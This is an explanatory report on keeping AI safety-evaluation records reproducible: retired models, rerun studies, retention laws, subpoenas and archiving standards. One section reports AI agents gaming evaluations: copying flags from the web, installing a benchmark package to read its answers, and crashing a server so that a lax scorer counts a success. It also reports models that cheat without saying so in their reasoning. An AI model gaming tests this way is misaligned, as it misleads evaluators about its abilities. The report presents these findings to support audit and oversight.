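A provider may keep a model after retiring it. Facchini's review cites Anthropic's pledge to preserve the weights of its generally available models for as long as the company exists. This is valuable because once every copy of a model's weights is gone, nobody can recover the exact model. If an accident raises questions about an old safety claim, Anthropic should still have the most important part of the system it tested.

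The pledge commits Anthropic to keeping the weights but not to letting outsiders use them. An auditor would need Anthropic to load the old model onto suitable machines and either give her access or run her tests for her. Anthropic has good reason not to hand over the files, since a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. But if the company alone decides who may test an old model, it can refuse an auditor whose findings might embarrass it.

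To recreate the system that the evaluators tested, the auditor would need not only the weights but also the system prompt, filters, settings and serving software from the same date. The old weights and original scaffold might come close enough for a test of raw ability without safeguards, but she would also need the filters to test how often the public product refused dangerous requests.

She would also want proof that the files are the right ones, such as a matching hash published at the time of the test. Without that, she would depend on the company's own records. A promise that lasts for the company's lifetime also doesn't cover what happens to the weights if the company fails, which could be when creditors, customers and courts most want to examine its safety claims.

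After OpenAI shuts down a model, developers may "in some cases" be able to keep using it by paying for dedicated capacity. An auditor with enough money could ask OpenAI's sales team for this, but access is not guaranteed. It is also unclear whether the dedicated version would have the same filters and settings as the old public one.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that a provider of closed models could largely solve the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving users reason to trust that it will do both. They knew of no provider that did all three. With an open-weight model, researchers can keep a copy of the weights and run it as long as they have the hardware. They still need to record the software, settings and type of machine, because these can change the output even when the weights are identical.

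## Attempts to rerun published evaluations, and what saved transcripts show

A changed or retired model is one of several obstacles to rerunning an evaluation. The most direct evidence on how these obstacles compare comes from software engineering studies that use hosted models for tasks such as translating code or finding security flaws. Most of these studies don't test dangerous abilities, but they rely on the same kinds of endpoints, scripts and scorers, so outsiders rerunning a safety evaluation can expect similar problems.

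### The five studies that still ran

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers with language-model experiments from two leading 2024 conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and only 18 of those seemed to come with complete, working code and data. The team could run only five of the 18 studies.

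The team repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, spending at most $500 per study. It counted a published number as reproduced if it fell within the range covering the middle 95% of the new results. In each study, at least one of the numbers the team checked fell outside that range.

| Task in the original study | Published numbers reproduced | Model version in the original |
|---|---|---|
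| Translating code | 0 of 2 | Not stated |
| Summarising code | None | Not stated |
| Writing search patterns for text | 5 of 26 | Stated, but the rerun used a later one |
| Finding security flaws | About two-thirds | Not stated |
| Sorting the entries in system logs | 25 of 32 | Stated |

The code-translation study had the largest gap. It reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but in the reruns the figure was between 45.6% and 55.3%. The paper didn't specify the GPT-4 version, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one, and the reruns can't show what caused the gap.

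In four of the five studies, the rerun used, or may have used, a different model version from the original. The numbers held up best in the remaining study, but one case is very weak evidence that stating the version helps.

Whether a number passed also depended on how much the results varied. In the study of security flaws, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same test, so almost any plausible published figure would have passed. In the log study, some numbers failed by 0.001 because the reruns hardly varied. An auditor who reruns the 30-of-100 hacking test and gets 36 can't tell whether that is a real change unless the developer ran the test several times and kept each result.

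### Missing files were a bigger problem than retired models

Most of the 85 papers could not be reproduced, even with a working model. Thirty-five had no code or data, and another 15 had files too incomplete to recover. Eight papers identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

Of the 13 studies that looked complete but wouldn't run, six lacked files, such as scripts or modules that the code tried to load. Three depended on retired models. The other four had missing instructions, conflicting software versions, code that wouldn't start or poor handling of errors.

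Those three studies might all have failed to run even if the old models had stayed online, because two also had faulty code and the third relied on a discontinued interface to another service. For two of the five studies that did run, the team could repeat only the parts that used models still available.

The balance could be different for safety evaluations. A developer rerunning its own test probably has the files and may have kept the model, while an outside auditor may have neither. But the study suggests that preserving model weights without the scripts would achieve little.

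A reviewer's approval was a poor guide to whether the files worked. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, has a "reusable" badge for papers whose code and data reviewers have found complete and usable. About a year after the conferences, eight of the 15 or 16 papers with this badge (Angermeir and colleagues' figures imply both totals) no longer met the requirements or never had. Four had incomplete files, three had files that didn't work and one had inadequate instructions. Most of the files hadn't changed since the conferences, so the reviewers probably overlooked some of the problems, although a retired model or an updated software package can also break unchanged files.

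### What a count of retired models can show

Retired models may become a more common obstacle to rerunning evaluations as the literature ages. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract model names from the abstracts of biomedical papers, and looked up when the 50 most common models were due to retire. They found 8,931 mentions of these models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model had already retired when the paper was published or was due to retire within the next two years. In 2.9%, it had already retired. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 is an extreme case, since 57 of the 172 papers that mentioned it appeared after its retirement.

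This kind of count compares two dates. It can show that readers won't be able to send new requests to the named model through its provider's standard service. Nobody tried to rerun the tests in the 5,242 papers, so the count doesn't show whether the results would have changed, or whether the researchers saved the model's outputs. The percentages refer to mentions of models, so a paper that tested three models counts three times.

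The 41.6% could be too low. Wolfrath and colleagues gave all mentions of GPT-4 the retirement date of 23 October 2026, but OpenAI had shut down the March 2023 snapshot seven months earlier. They also treated GPT-4o, the second most common model, as having no retirement date, so the share will rise if OpenAI retires it soon. The share could also be too high, because a retired model may still be available from another host. All of this is hard to correct for because the abstracts often leave out the exact model version.

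When a paper about a model appears, the model has usually been available for some time. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 papers and reports published between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days at publication (395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints). Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for about 16 months, so a paper published 281 days after its release would have left readers about seven months to repeat the work.

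Only seven of the 40 records identified a model precisely, for example by a dated snapshot, and only three repeated any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the records for variety and was the only person to code them, with a language model's help, so these figures don't show how common such gaps are in general. A developer that publishes its safety tests on the day it releases a model also avoids the delay, but independent researchers who want to check those tests still face it, and their results may appear only months before the model is retired.

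Iacono argues that an old result can still be good, but that researchers should report it as a dated observation. "This snapshot solved 30 tasks in March 2026" remains true after the model is retired, whereas "Language models can solve 30 of these tasks" may be false within months.

### Rereading old transcripts

An auditor who can't rerun a test may still be able to read its transcripts, which can change how she interprets the score. Lee and colleagues gave a hacking agent a web search tool and ran it on NYU CTF Bench. It solved 24.07% of the puzzles, compared with 12.59% without the tool.

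The agent's hacking scores nearly doubled with web search, but the team found 71 attempts to cheat in the logs, so the scores alone don't show how much its ability improved. In 63 of the attempts the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in eight it found and used a published solution. In one case it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags, and printed the one it needed.

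The paper doesn't give a corrected score, but its figures set limits on one. The percentages fit three models tried on 180 puzzles each, or 540 combinations, which makes 130 solved with web search and 68 without. If each of the 71 attempts led to a separate success, the number of honest successes was

$$130 - 71 = 59, \qquad \frac{59}{540} \approx 10.9\%.$$

Excluding cheating, the score with web search therefore lies between 10.9% and 24.07%, and it may be no better than the score without web search. Lee and colleagues built this agent to look for cheating and told it to begin with a web search, so the count of 71 attempts isn't an estimate of how often agents normally cheat.

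The team had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of its three models, out of a follow-up test in the same project because the model had been deprecated. In that test, the team told the original agent not to use anything it already knew about a puzzle. The success rate for the other two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, though the instruction may also have discouraged some legitimate use of knowledge.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has searched for cheating in transcripts it had collected for other purposes. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench contained a success due to cheating. The share was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks a model to exploit a known software flaw. In one CVE-Bench test, GPT-4o flooded the target server with random data until it stopped responding. The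 scorer checked only whether the server had gone down, so it recorded a success. CAISI found that several models had exploited the same loopholes in particular tasks, so a small overall rate can hide a few tasks whose scores are nearly worthless.

Outsiders can do the same work if evaluators release their logs. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues analysed 364 logs from the entry that led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard on 30 March 2026, with a reported score of 81.8%. This benchmark tests agents that work through a command line, and AI developers cite it in their reports on new models. Stein and colleagues found that the entry's scaffold had given the model a file of notes, which clearly contained the exact answers to two tasks.

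To estimate the effect, they replaced the result of each run in which the agent referred to the notes with that of the next-best entry using the same model. The score fell to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from first place to 14th. This adjustment may be too harsh, since the notes for other tasks may have been harmless. The notes don't seem to be public, so outsiders could not have noticed the problem without the logs.

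Stein and colleagues also found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), and describe this as nearly four times as many examples as previous audits had found. The audits may have covered different logs, so the rate of cheating was not necessarily four times as high. CAISI's 0.3% is also a share of all logs, not just the successful ones. Still, a second search with a better tool can evidently find more examples, which is a reason to keep the transcripts after the first review.

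Evaluators can also use saved logs to check how much a newly discovered loophole affected results. Agents on SWE-bench, the test of code repair, could sometimes find the official fix in the project's version history. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, others could later assess the effect on the leaderboard because the benchmark's public repository held the logs. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run the test without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether agents should have internet access.

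Some errors come from the evaluators' own tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a large comparison of agents that included TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents. After finishing their TAU-bench runs, the researchers found in the logs that the official agent's instructions included examples from the test itself. They removed those results.

All these errors made models look more capable than they were. Tool errors and refusals can make them look less capable. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which mistakes in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. If that were true of the 70 failures in the hacking example, more than 35 of them might be due more to a clumsy scaffold than to gaps in the model's knowledge of hacking. A better scaffold could then make the model considerably more dangerous without changing its weights.

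### Why totals aren't enough

Evaluators who don't want to release or store full transcripts may be tempted to keep just the final score. Reynolds shows what they would lose. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the score on task $i$ between two tests, and $N$ the number of tasks. The net change and the average movement per task are

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\delta_i|.$$

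Gains and losses cancel out in $L$ but not in INS (item instability). Suppose two versions of a model each solve 30 of the 100 hacking tasks, so the net change is zero. INS is also zero if they solved the same 30 tasks, but it is 0.60 if the second version solved 30 different ones, because the results of 60 tasks changed. If the new successes are all break-ins to live servers and the old ones were all simple code-breaking puzzles, the second version is probably more dangerous despite its identical score.

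This kind of cancellation occurred in an experiment Reynolds describes, which added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median net change was 0.68 percentage points, while the median movement per item was 6.78 points. The combinations share questions and related models, so their results aren't independent.

Even INS leaves out repeated failures, however serious they are. If a model fails the same ten tasks in both tests, those tasks add nothing to either measure, so an auditor needs the actual scores as well as the changes.

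Reynolds wants evaluators to keep an identifier, output and score for each item, along with the prompts, tool settings, repeated runs, scorer's decisions and exact model build. They don't have to publish all of it. Controlled access for auditors may be enough, as may derived data detailed enough to check the later claim.

### Questions that no transcript can answer

A transcript can't show what a model would have done under conditions the original evaluation didn't test. Lee and colleagues stopped each attempt after about $3 of model use, and running out of budget was one of the most common reasons for failure. Their logs can show that a model was still working when it reached the limit, but not whether it would have found the flag for $30, which matters to someone worried about a well-funded attacker.

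Cheating leaves a similar gap in a run's log. When GPT-5 copied a Cybench flag from the web, it didn't have to solve the puzzle, so the log doesn't show whether it could have. Counting the run as a success may overstate the model's ability, and counting it as a failure may understate it. In a safety evaluation, it is better to mark the result as unknown or repeat the run while the model is still available. If many runs are affected, the whole test may be of little use. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

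Transcripts are also better evidence of what a model did than of why. UK AISI found that every model in its analysis tried to cheat on some hacking tests, but the models often produced no written reasoning about the cheating. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the institute didn't have full access to the reasoning. Asking the models afterwards didn't settle the question either, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even a complete log of a model's actions may therefore not help an investigator tell whether it knowingly broke a rule.

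Old transcripts cannot show how a later version of a model would behave. A developer that changes the model's safety filter, for example, has to run new tests to find out what the new filter lets through, because the saved refusals came from the old one.

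## What laws require developers and evaluators to keep

An auditor can use test transcripts later only if someone has kept them and has to hand them over. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States require some developers to keep descriptions or summaries of their safety tests, but not everything an outsider would need to rerun them. In December 2025, New York enacted a rule that came much closer to requiring this, but replaced it three months later.

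### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that put AI on the European market, wherever they are based (scope article, in law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

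The rules for high-risk systems are more detailed. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation that includes its testing procedures, the main features of the test data, the test logs, and signed, dated test reports. It must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market and show it to national authorities on request. Each EU country must also decide how the documentation will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt. An auditor could use these files to inspect a test and perhaps rescore it, but the provider doesn't have to keep the old system working.

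These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The amendments also let smaller companies submit simplified documentation, but they don't change the ten-year period.

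High-risk systems must also log events automatically while in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep these logs for at least six months. The logs record live operation, not tests, so they would mainly help someone investigating a recent accident. By the time of an audit two years later, the company may have lawfully deleted them.

Most tests for dangerous abilities fall under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. The provider must keep up-to-date documentation of how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) on request. Under the Act, the most powerful models may pose "systemic risk", and their providers must also evaluate them for such risks and document their adversarial testing.

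The Act sets no general retention period for this documentation. But a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The explicit ten-year duty therefore applies to an American developer's representative but not to Mistral, which is French.

### Retention orders and access to models

The 2026 amendments let the AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents needed to assess whether it is complying with the Act. Such an order could cover transcripts, task files and model weights. The AI Office can fine a company that disobeys, but the list of breaches that can lead to daily penalty payments doesn't specifically include ignoring a retention order.

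The power applies only to certain AI systems, mainly those built by the same company as the underlying model, and to systems in very large online platforms and search engines. A hacking test is usually evidence about the model itself, so it isn't clear how much of a developer's model evaluations an order could cover. An order also can't preserve anything the company deleted before receiving it.

The European Commission can run its own tests on general-purpose models. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access the provider's employees have. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

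With that much access, the Commission could probably repeat the developer's 100 hacking tasks on a current model, if it also had the tasks and the scaffold. But the regulation doesn't require providers to keep a model after retiring it, and the right of access is of very little use if the provider has deleted the weights.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access. This helps keep the test questions secret, but the Commission and its experts may then hold the only transcripts of the test, and the provider would have no copy to compare them with.

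### What the ten-year term in the Code of Practice covers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) reports that signatories must store model documentation for at least ten years.

Under Measure 1.1, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories update their "Model Documentation" when something changes and keep previous versions until ten years after the model went on the market. This prevents earlier versions from being overwritten, as happens with public model cards. But the documentation form covers details such as the model's name, release date, architecture, training data and energy use, so it would help an auditor establish which model the developer tested but not how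 the test went.

For models with systemic risk, Measure 10.1 of the Code's safety chapter calls for a detailed description of the evaluations and their results, but that description can leave out most of the transcripts. The Future of Life Institute gives the minimum retention period as ten years for records of safety and risk management and five years for reports on serious incidents.

The chapter does require some raw material. A developer's report to the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose the model attempted each of the 100 hacking tasks once and cheated on five of them. The chance that five random transcripts include none of the cheating is

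$$\frac{\binom{95}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}} \approx 0.77.$$

The samples would be much more likely to reveal a common problem. If the model had refused 40 tasks, the chance that the samples would include none of the refusals would be only about 7%. The AI Office can also ask for more samples later, so signatories have good reason to keep all the transcripts.

A ten-year retention period is long enough for most enforcement, but not all. The European Commission can fine a provider up to five years after a breach ends. Investigative steps such as requests for documents restart this five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years. If a provider breaks a rule throughout the three years that a model is on sale, the ordinary deadline falls eight years after release, and the latest possible deadline falls 13 years after. The provider could have discarded the documentation by then, although the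 Commission would probably have obtained copies when it first asked for them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

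New York's law, set out in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but it must explain any redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 has the same five-year rule.

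This rule requires developers to keep very little of the evaluation record. If a developer publishes "30 of 100 tasks solved" with no redactions, the retention duty doesn't apply. If it redacts the names of ten tasks, it must keep those names, but not the task files, the transcripts or the model.

Enforcement of the New York rule also looks weak. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but failing to keep the unredacted information isn't expressly among the violations that carry these penalties. A developer could still face a penalty for deleting transcripts if it had promised in its safety framework to keep them, because failing to follow its own framework is one of those violations.

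Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception gives a careful developer a reason to keep evidence that it had good grounds for a safety claim, though a developer with something to hide may prefer to have no record.

### The replication rule that New York replaced

The first version of the RAISE Act was much more demanding. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required large developers to keep information on their specific tests and results, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterward.

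Under the old text, a developer that released a model in January 2027 and withdrew it three years later would have had to keep the test information until January 2035. Under the current law, it could delete any redacted information in 2032, assuming the five years run from publication. The old definition of "deploy" also included most use by the developer itself, so withdrawing the model from public sale might not have started the five-year period.

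Even this rule might not have let an auditor reproduce a score, because it would have preserved the test procedure but not the model, and it didn't clearly cover transcripts. It also required developers to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible". But an auditor who had a preserved copy of the model would have known how to run the same test on it. The maximum penalties, which also applied to the retention duty, were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

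The governor signed this version on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that replaced it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, around 19 March, so it may have been in force for about a week. New York's new AI oversight office can make rules to implement the current law, but it is uncertain whether those rules could bring back a replication duty.

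### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers only software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, but it requires an independent auditor to have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

The summary includes each group's selection or scoring rate and its "impact ratio", which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. A reader can check the division but not the underlying data. The city's rules require the employer to keep the summary online for at least six months after last using the tool, but set no retention period for the auditor's data or calculations. A candidate can ask for the employer's data retention policy, but the law doesn't specify how long the employer must keep data.

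| Rule | What to keep | Who keeps it | How long | Who may demand it | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk documentation (from 2027 or 2028) | Test procedures, logs and reports | Provider | 10 years from market release | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Inspect, perhaps rescore |
| EU AI Act, automatic logs (from 2027 or 2028) | Events during use | Provider and user organisation | At least 6 months | The same authorities | Inspect an incident, not a test |
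| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Description of testing, with results | Provider, and a representative if it is outside the EU | 10 years for the representative's copy | AI Office and national authorities | Inspect |
| EU retention order | Whatever the AI Office specifies | Company that receives the order | As ordered | AI Office | Possibly rerun |
| EU Code of Practice | Model documentation and descriptions of evaluations | Signatory | 10 years | AI Office | Inspect |
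| California's SB 53 | Unredacted versions of redacted passages | Developer | 5 years | No specific right of access | Inspect those passages |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Unredacted versions of redacted passages | Developer | 5 years | No specific right of access | Inspect those passages |
| RAISE Act, first version (replaced) | Specific tests and results | Large developer | Deployment plus 5 years | No specific right to the test records | Repeat the procedure, if the model survived |
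| New York City's bias-audit law | Summary of results | Employer | 6 months after last use | Anyone, since it is public | Inspect the summary |

### Subpoenas and litigation holds

An investigation or a lawsuit can require a company to keep far more than these laws do. On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that an agency can issue before going to court. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

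The FTC can act against companies that mislead their customers. If a developer advertised a model as safe, its evaluation record could show whether it had good grounds for saying so. The agency can also question the people involved. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Testimony can help explain an incomplete record, though executives may not remember how someone configured a test container a year earlier.

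The FTC's standard instructions for these demands tell the recipient to suspend routine deletion of anything relevant to the investigation. Curi's reports don't describe the preservation terms of the demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. In any case, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, even if the investigation hasn't started yet.

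Private lawsuits have a similar effect. In American civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. The company's lawyers then usually issue a litigation hold, which tells staff to stop deleting relevant material. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about its chatbot's safety, so OpenAI must now keep material relevant to that case.

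A court can also order a company to keep particular data. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under the order ended in September 2025.

These measures are powerful, but they depend on someone noticing a problem. If a developer routinely deletes its transcripts after six months and no one expects a lawsuit during that time, it has probably done nothing wrong under these rules. Even when a developer should have kept electronic files, a federal court can generally impose the harshest sanctions for losing them, such as telling the jury to assume the files were unfavourable to the developer, only if the developer meant to deprive the other side of them. If the developer was merely careless, the court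 can order milder remedies, which don't recover the lost transcripts.

It is also unclear how far a legal hold would extend beyond documents. A lawyer would probably tell staff to keep emails and test reports, but may not think of the container images, the scorer or the weights of a model due for retirement. A judge model hosted by a rival is even harder to preserve, because the company under the hold doesn't control it.

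### When outside evaluators run the tests

The AI laws above put most of their retention duties on developers. New York's law requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in their assessments, but it doesn't require the evaluators to keep anything.

Developers have recently given some evaluators much closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for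 delays.

These terms cover what the public can read and when. A right to publish a report doesn't settle who stores the transcripts, how long they keep them or whether the evaluator may take copies. If METR's staff work on Anthropic's computers and leave the logs there, Anthropic controls the evidence for a report that is supposed to be independent. If METR keeps its own copy, it takes on the cost and risk of storing another company's secrets.

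State retention rules may also not require anyone to keep the passages that a developer redacts from an evaluator's report. New York's five-year rule applies when a developer redacts a document that it publishes to comply with the law, and an evaluator's own report probably isn't such a document. The developer and evaluator could easily fix this by agreeing that both will keep the unredacted report.

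Evaluators may soon have to respond directly to investigators. Curi reports that the FTC plans to send demands to "third party AI organizations", though it isn't clear whether these include evaluators. An evaluator that received a demand would have little to hand over if it had kept only its final report.

The EU has gone slightly further for the experts whom the European Commission appoints to test models. They must commit to protecting the confidentiality and integrity of the sensitive information they receive and to keeping it available to the Commission. The Commission's regulation doesn't set a retention period or specify which parts of the test an expert must save.

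### How financial auditors keep their working papers

Financial auditing has dealt with a similar problem for longer. In 2001, staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen destroyed documents about its client Enron, an energy company that was collapsing. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

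US securities rules require audit firms to keep their working papers, the records of what they checked and found, for seven years. The firm that signs the opinion holds the papers, so the client can't delete them. Auditors must also keep material that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter. An equivalent rule for AI evaluations would cover runs in which the model did something dangerous, even if the evaluator concluded that the model was safe.

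The PCAOB requires audit papers to be complete enough that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. This standard is more flexible than a fixed list of files, and it suits AI evaluations quite well because the important files for a hacking test differ from those for a deception test.

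Auditors have to assemble the final file by a fixed deadline after issuing their report. After that they can't remove anything, and anyone who adds a document has to record the date, their name and the reason. These rules make it harder to change the file after a scandal to make the evidence look better.

These rules probably work because firms are inspected regularly. Each year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects other firms that audit listed companies at least once every three years. Its inspectors select past audits and read the papers, whether or not anyone has complained, so a firm with poor records is likely to learn of the problem before a lawsuit. The PCAOB can also fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. By contrast, AI evaluators don't need a licence, and no regulator routinely inspects their old files.

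The comparison with financial audits has limits. Working papers let an inspector follow an audit but not repeat it, and if a question comes up, the client's contracts and bank statements usually still exist elsewhere. But a developer may retire a model that was evaluated for safety within a year or two, long before a seven-year retention period would end.

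## Archiving standards and proof that a record is unaltered

A retention rule is of little use to an auditor who can't find the files, open them or tell whether someone has changed them. Librarians and archivists have standards for each of these problems, designed mostly for web pages, documents and research data. The standards also suit most of an evaluation record, since transcripts, task files and scores are ordinary files. But outsiders can't copy a hosted model, so proving which model an evaluator tested requires other methods.

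### Saving a web page

The simplest defence against link rot is to save a copy of a page when citing it. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab built Perma.cc to do this for courts and scholars. As Perma.cc's *Perma Records & Links* explains, the author enters a web address, and the service visits the page, saves a copy and returns a permanent link to that copy. The author checks the copy and adds the link to the citation. After 24 hours, the author can no longer delete the copy.

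The author's check matters because a program can easily save the wrong thing, such as one of the mislabelled error pages in the Harvard study of Supreme Court links. Timing also matters, because the Internet Archive's crawler may visit a page months before or after an author reads it, while Perma.cc saves the page when the author asks.

Perma.cc keeps a screenshot and a WARC file, the standard format for web archives since 2009. The Library of Congress' *WARC, Web ARChive file format* describes a WARC file as a series of records, each with a header giving its date, type and length. The records can include the archiving software's request, the server's response and response code, and the network address of the machine that made the copy. These details could explain why a saved page differs from what someone else saw, for example if the site shows different text in different countries.

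A developer could use Perma.cc on release day to save its safety report and the danger threshold the report cites. However, according to Perma.cc's *FAQ*, the service saves only the page itself, so if the report links to ten task descriptions, someone has to save eleven pages. If the automatic capture fails, the author can upload an image or PDF instead, but then readers have to trust that the author's copy is genuine.

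Perma.cc makes its copy of a page private if the site's code excludes the service or if someone sends a valid copyright takedown notice. Only the account that made the copy and the organisations responsible for that account can then open it. Perma.cc doesn't guarantee that it will keep copies forever, though university libraries host them and it has a plan for preserving them if it shuts down.

### Names that last

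A dataset or program needs a lasting name as well as a copy. Many research archives assign a DOI (digital object identifier), a name that a central registry links to the current address. If the files move, their owner updates the registry so that the same DOI leads to the new address. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that this stability depends on social and contractual commitments. Someone has to keep the registry entry current, and the DOI itself doesn't let a reader check that the files are the original ones.

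Anyone with a file can compute its hash, and no maintainer can make that hash stand for a different file. Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code, identifies each saved version (a "commit") by a hash. Programmers can also give a version a readable name, called a tag, but they can move or delete the tag later. A safety report that cites test code should therefore give the commit hash.

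A file's hash doesn't show where the file is stored. In 2016, the removal of a small package called left-pad from the public registry npm broke the builds of thousands of other programs. A hash could have confirmed that a replacement copy was the right one, but only if someone still had a copy.

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, keeps copies of code and lets readers check that they are unaltered. Each identifier is a hash of a file, a folder or a saved version, and the archive can use it to look up its copy. If Software Heritage closed, a reader could still use the identifier to check a copy from somewhere else. The archive wouldn't help with secret test tasks, because it collects only public code.

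These identifiers use an older hash function, SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. This method requires preparing both files together, so the creator of a file could use it to swap in a different version later, but a stranger couldn't use it to replace someone else's existing file. In a dispute over a safety test, the creator may be the person under suspicion, so an evaluator should also record a hash from a stronger function such as SHA-256.

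### Packages and archives

An evaluation record may contain thousands of files, and copying it can easily leave some out. *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple way to detect missing files. A "bag" is a folder that contains the data files and a manifest, a text file listing every data file with its hash. The bag is "complete" if all the required and listed files are present, and "valid" if every hash also matches. People can open the files with ordinary software.

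BagIt also lets the sender leave out some files and list web addresses where the recipient can fetch them. This is convenient for container images, which can be very large, but the omitted files can become unreachable through link rot.

BagIt protects against accidental changes but not fraud, because someone who edits a transcript can compute its new hash and edit the manifest to match. Kunze and colleagues warn that the format isn't designed to withstand active attacks.

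A package also needs an organisation to look after it. The most widely used model of a digital archive is OAIS, the Open Archival Information System, which grew out of the work of space agencies. The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), treats an archive as an organisation with staff and procedures. The organisation accepts responsibility for preserving information and making it available to a "designated community", the people it expects to use it, who for safety tests might be regulators and accredited auditors. "Open" refers to how the standard was developed, so a closed deposit, which only authorised people may open, can also follow it.

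Dublin Core's *Open Archival Information System* lists three information packages: the one an archive receives, the one it stores and the one it gives to a reader. An archive could therefore store complete transcripts of a pathogen test, give a regulator all of them and give other researchers a redacted set.

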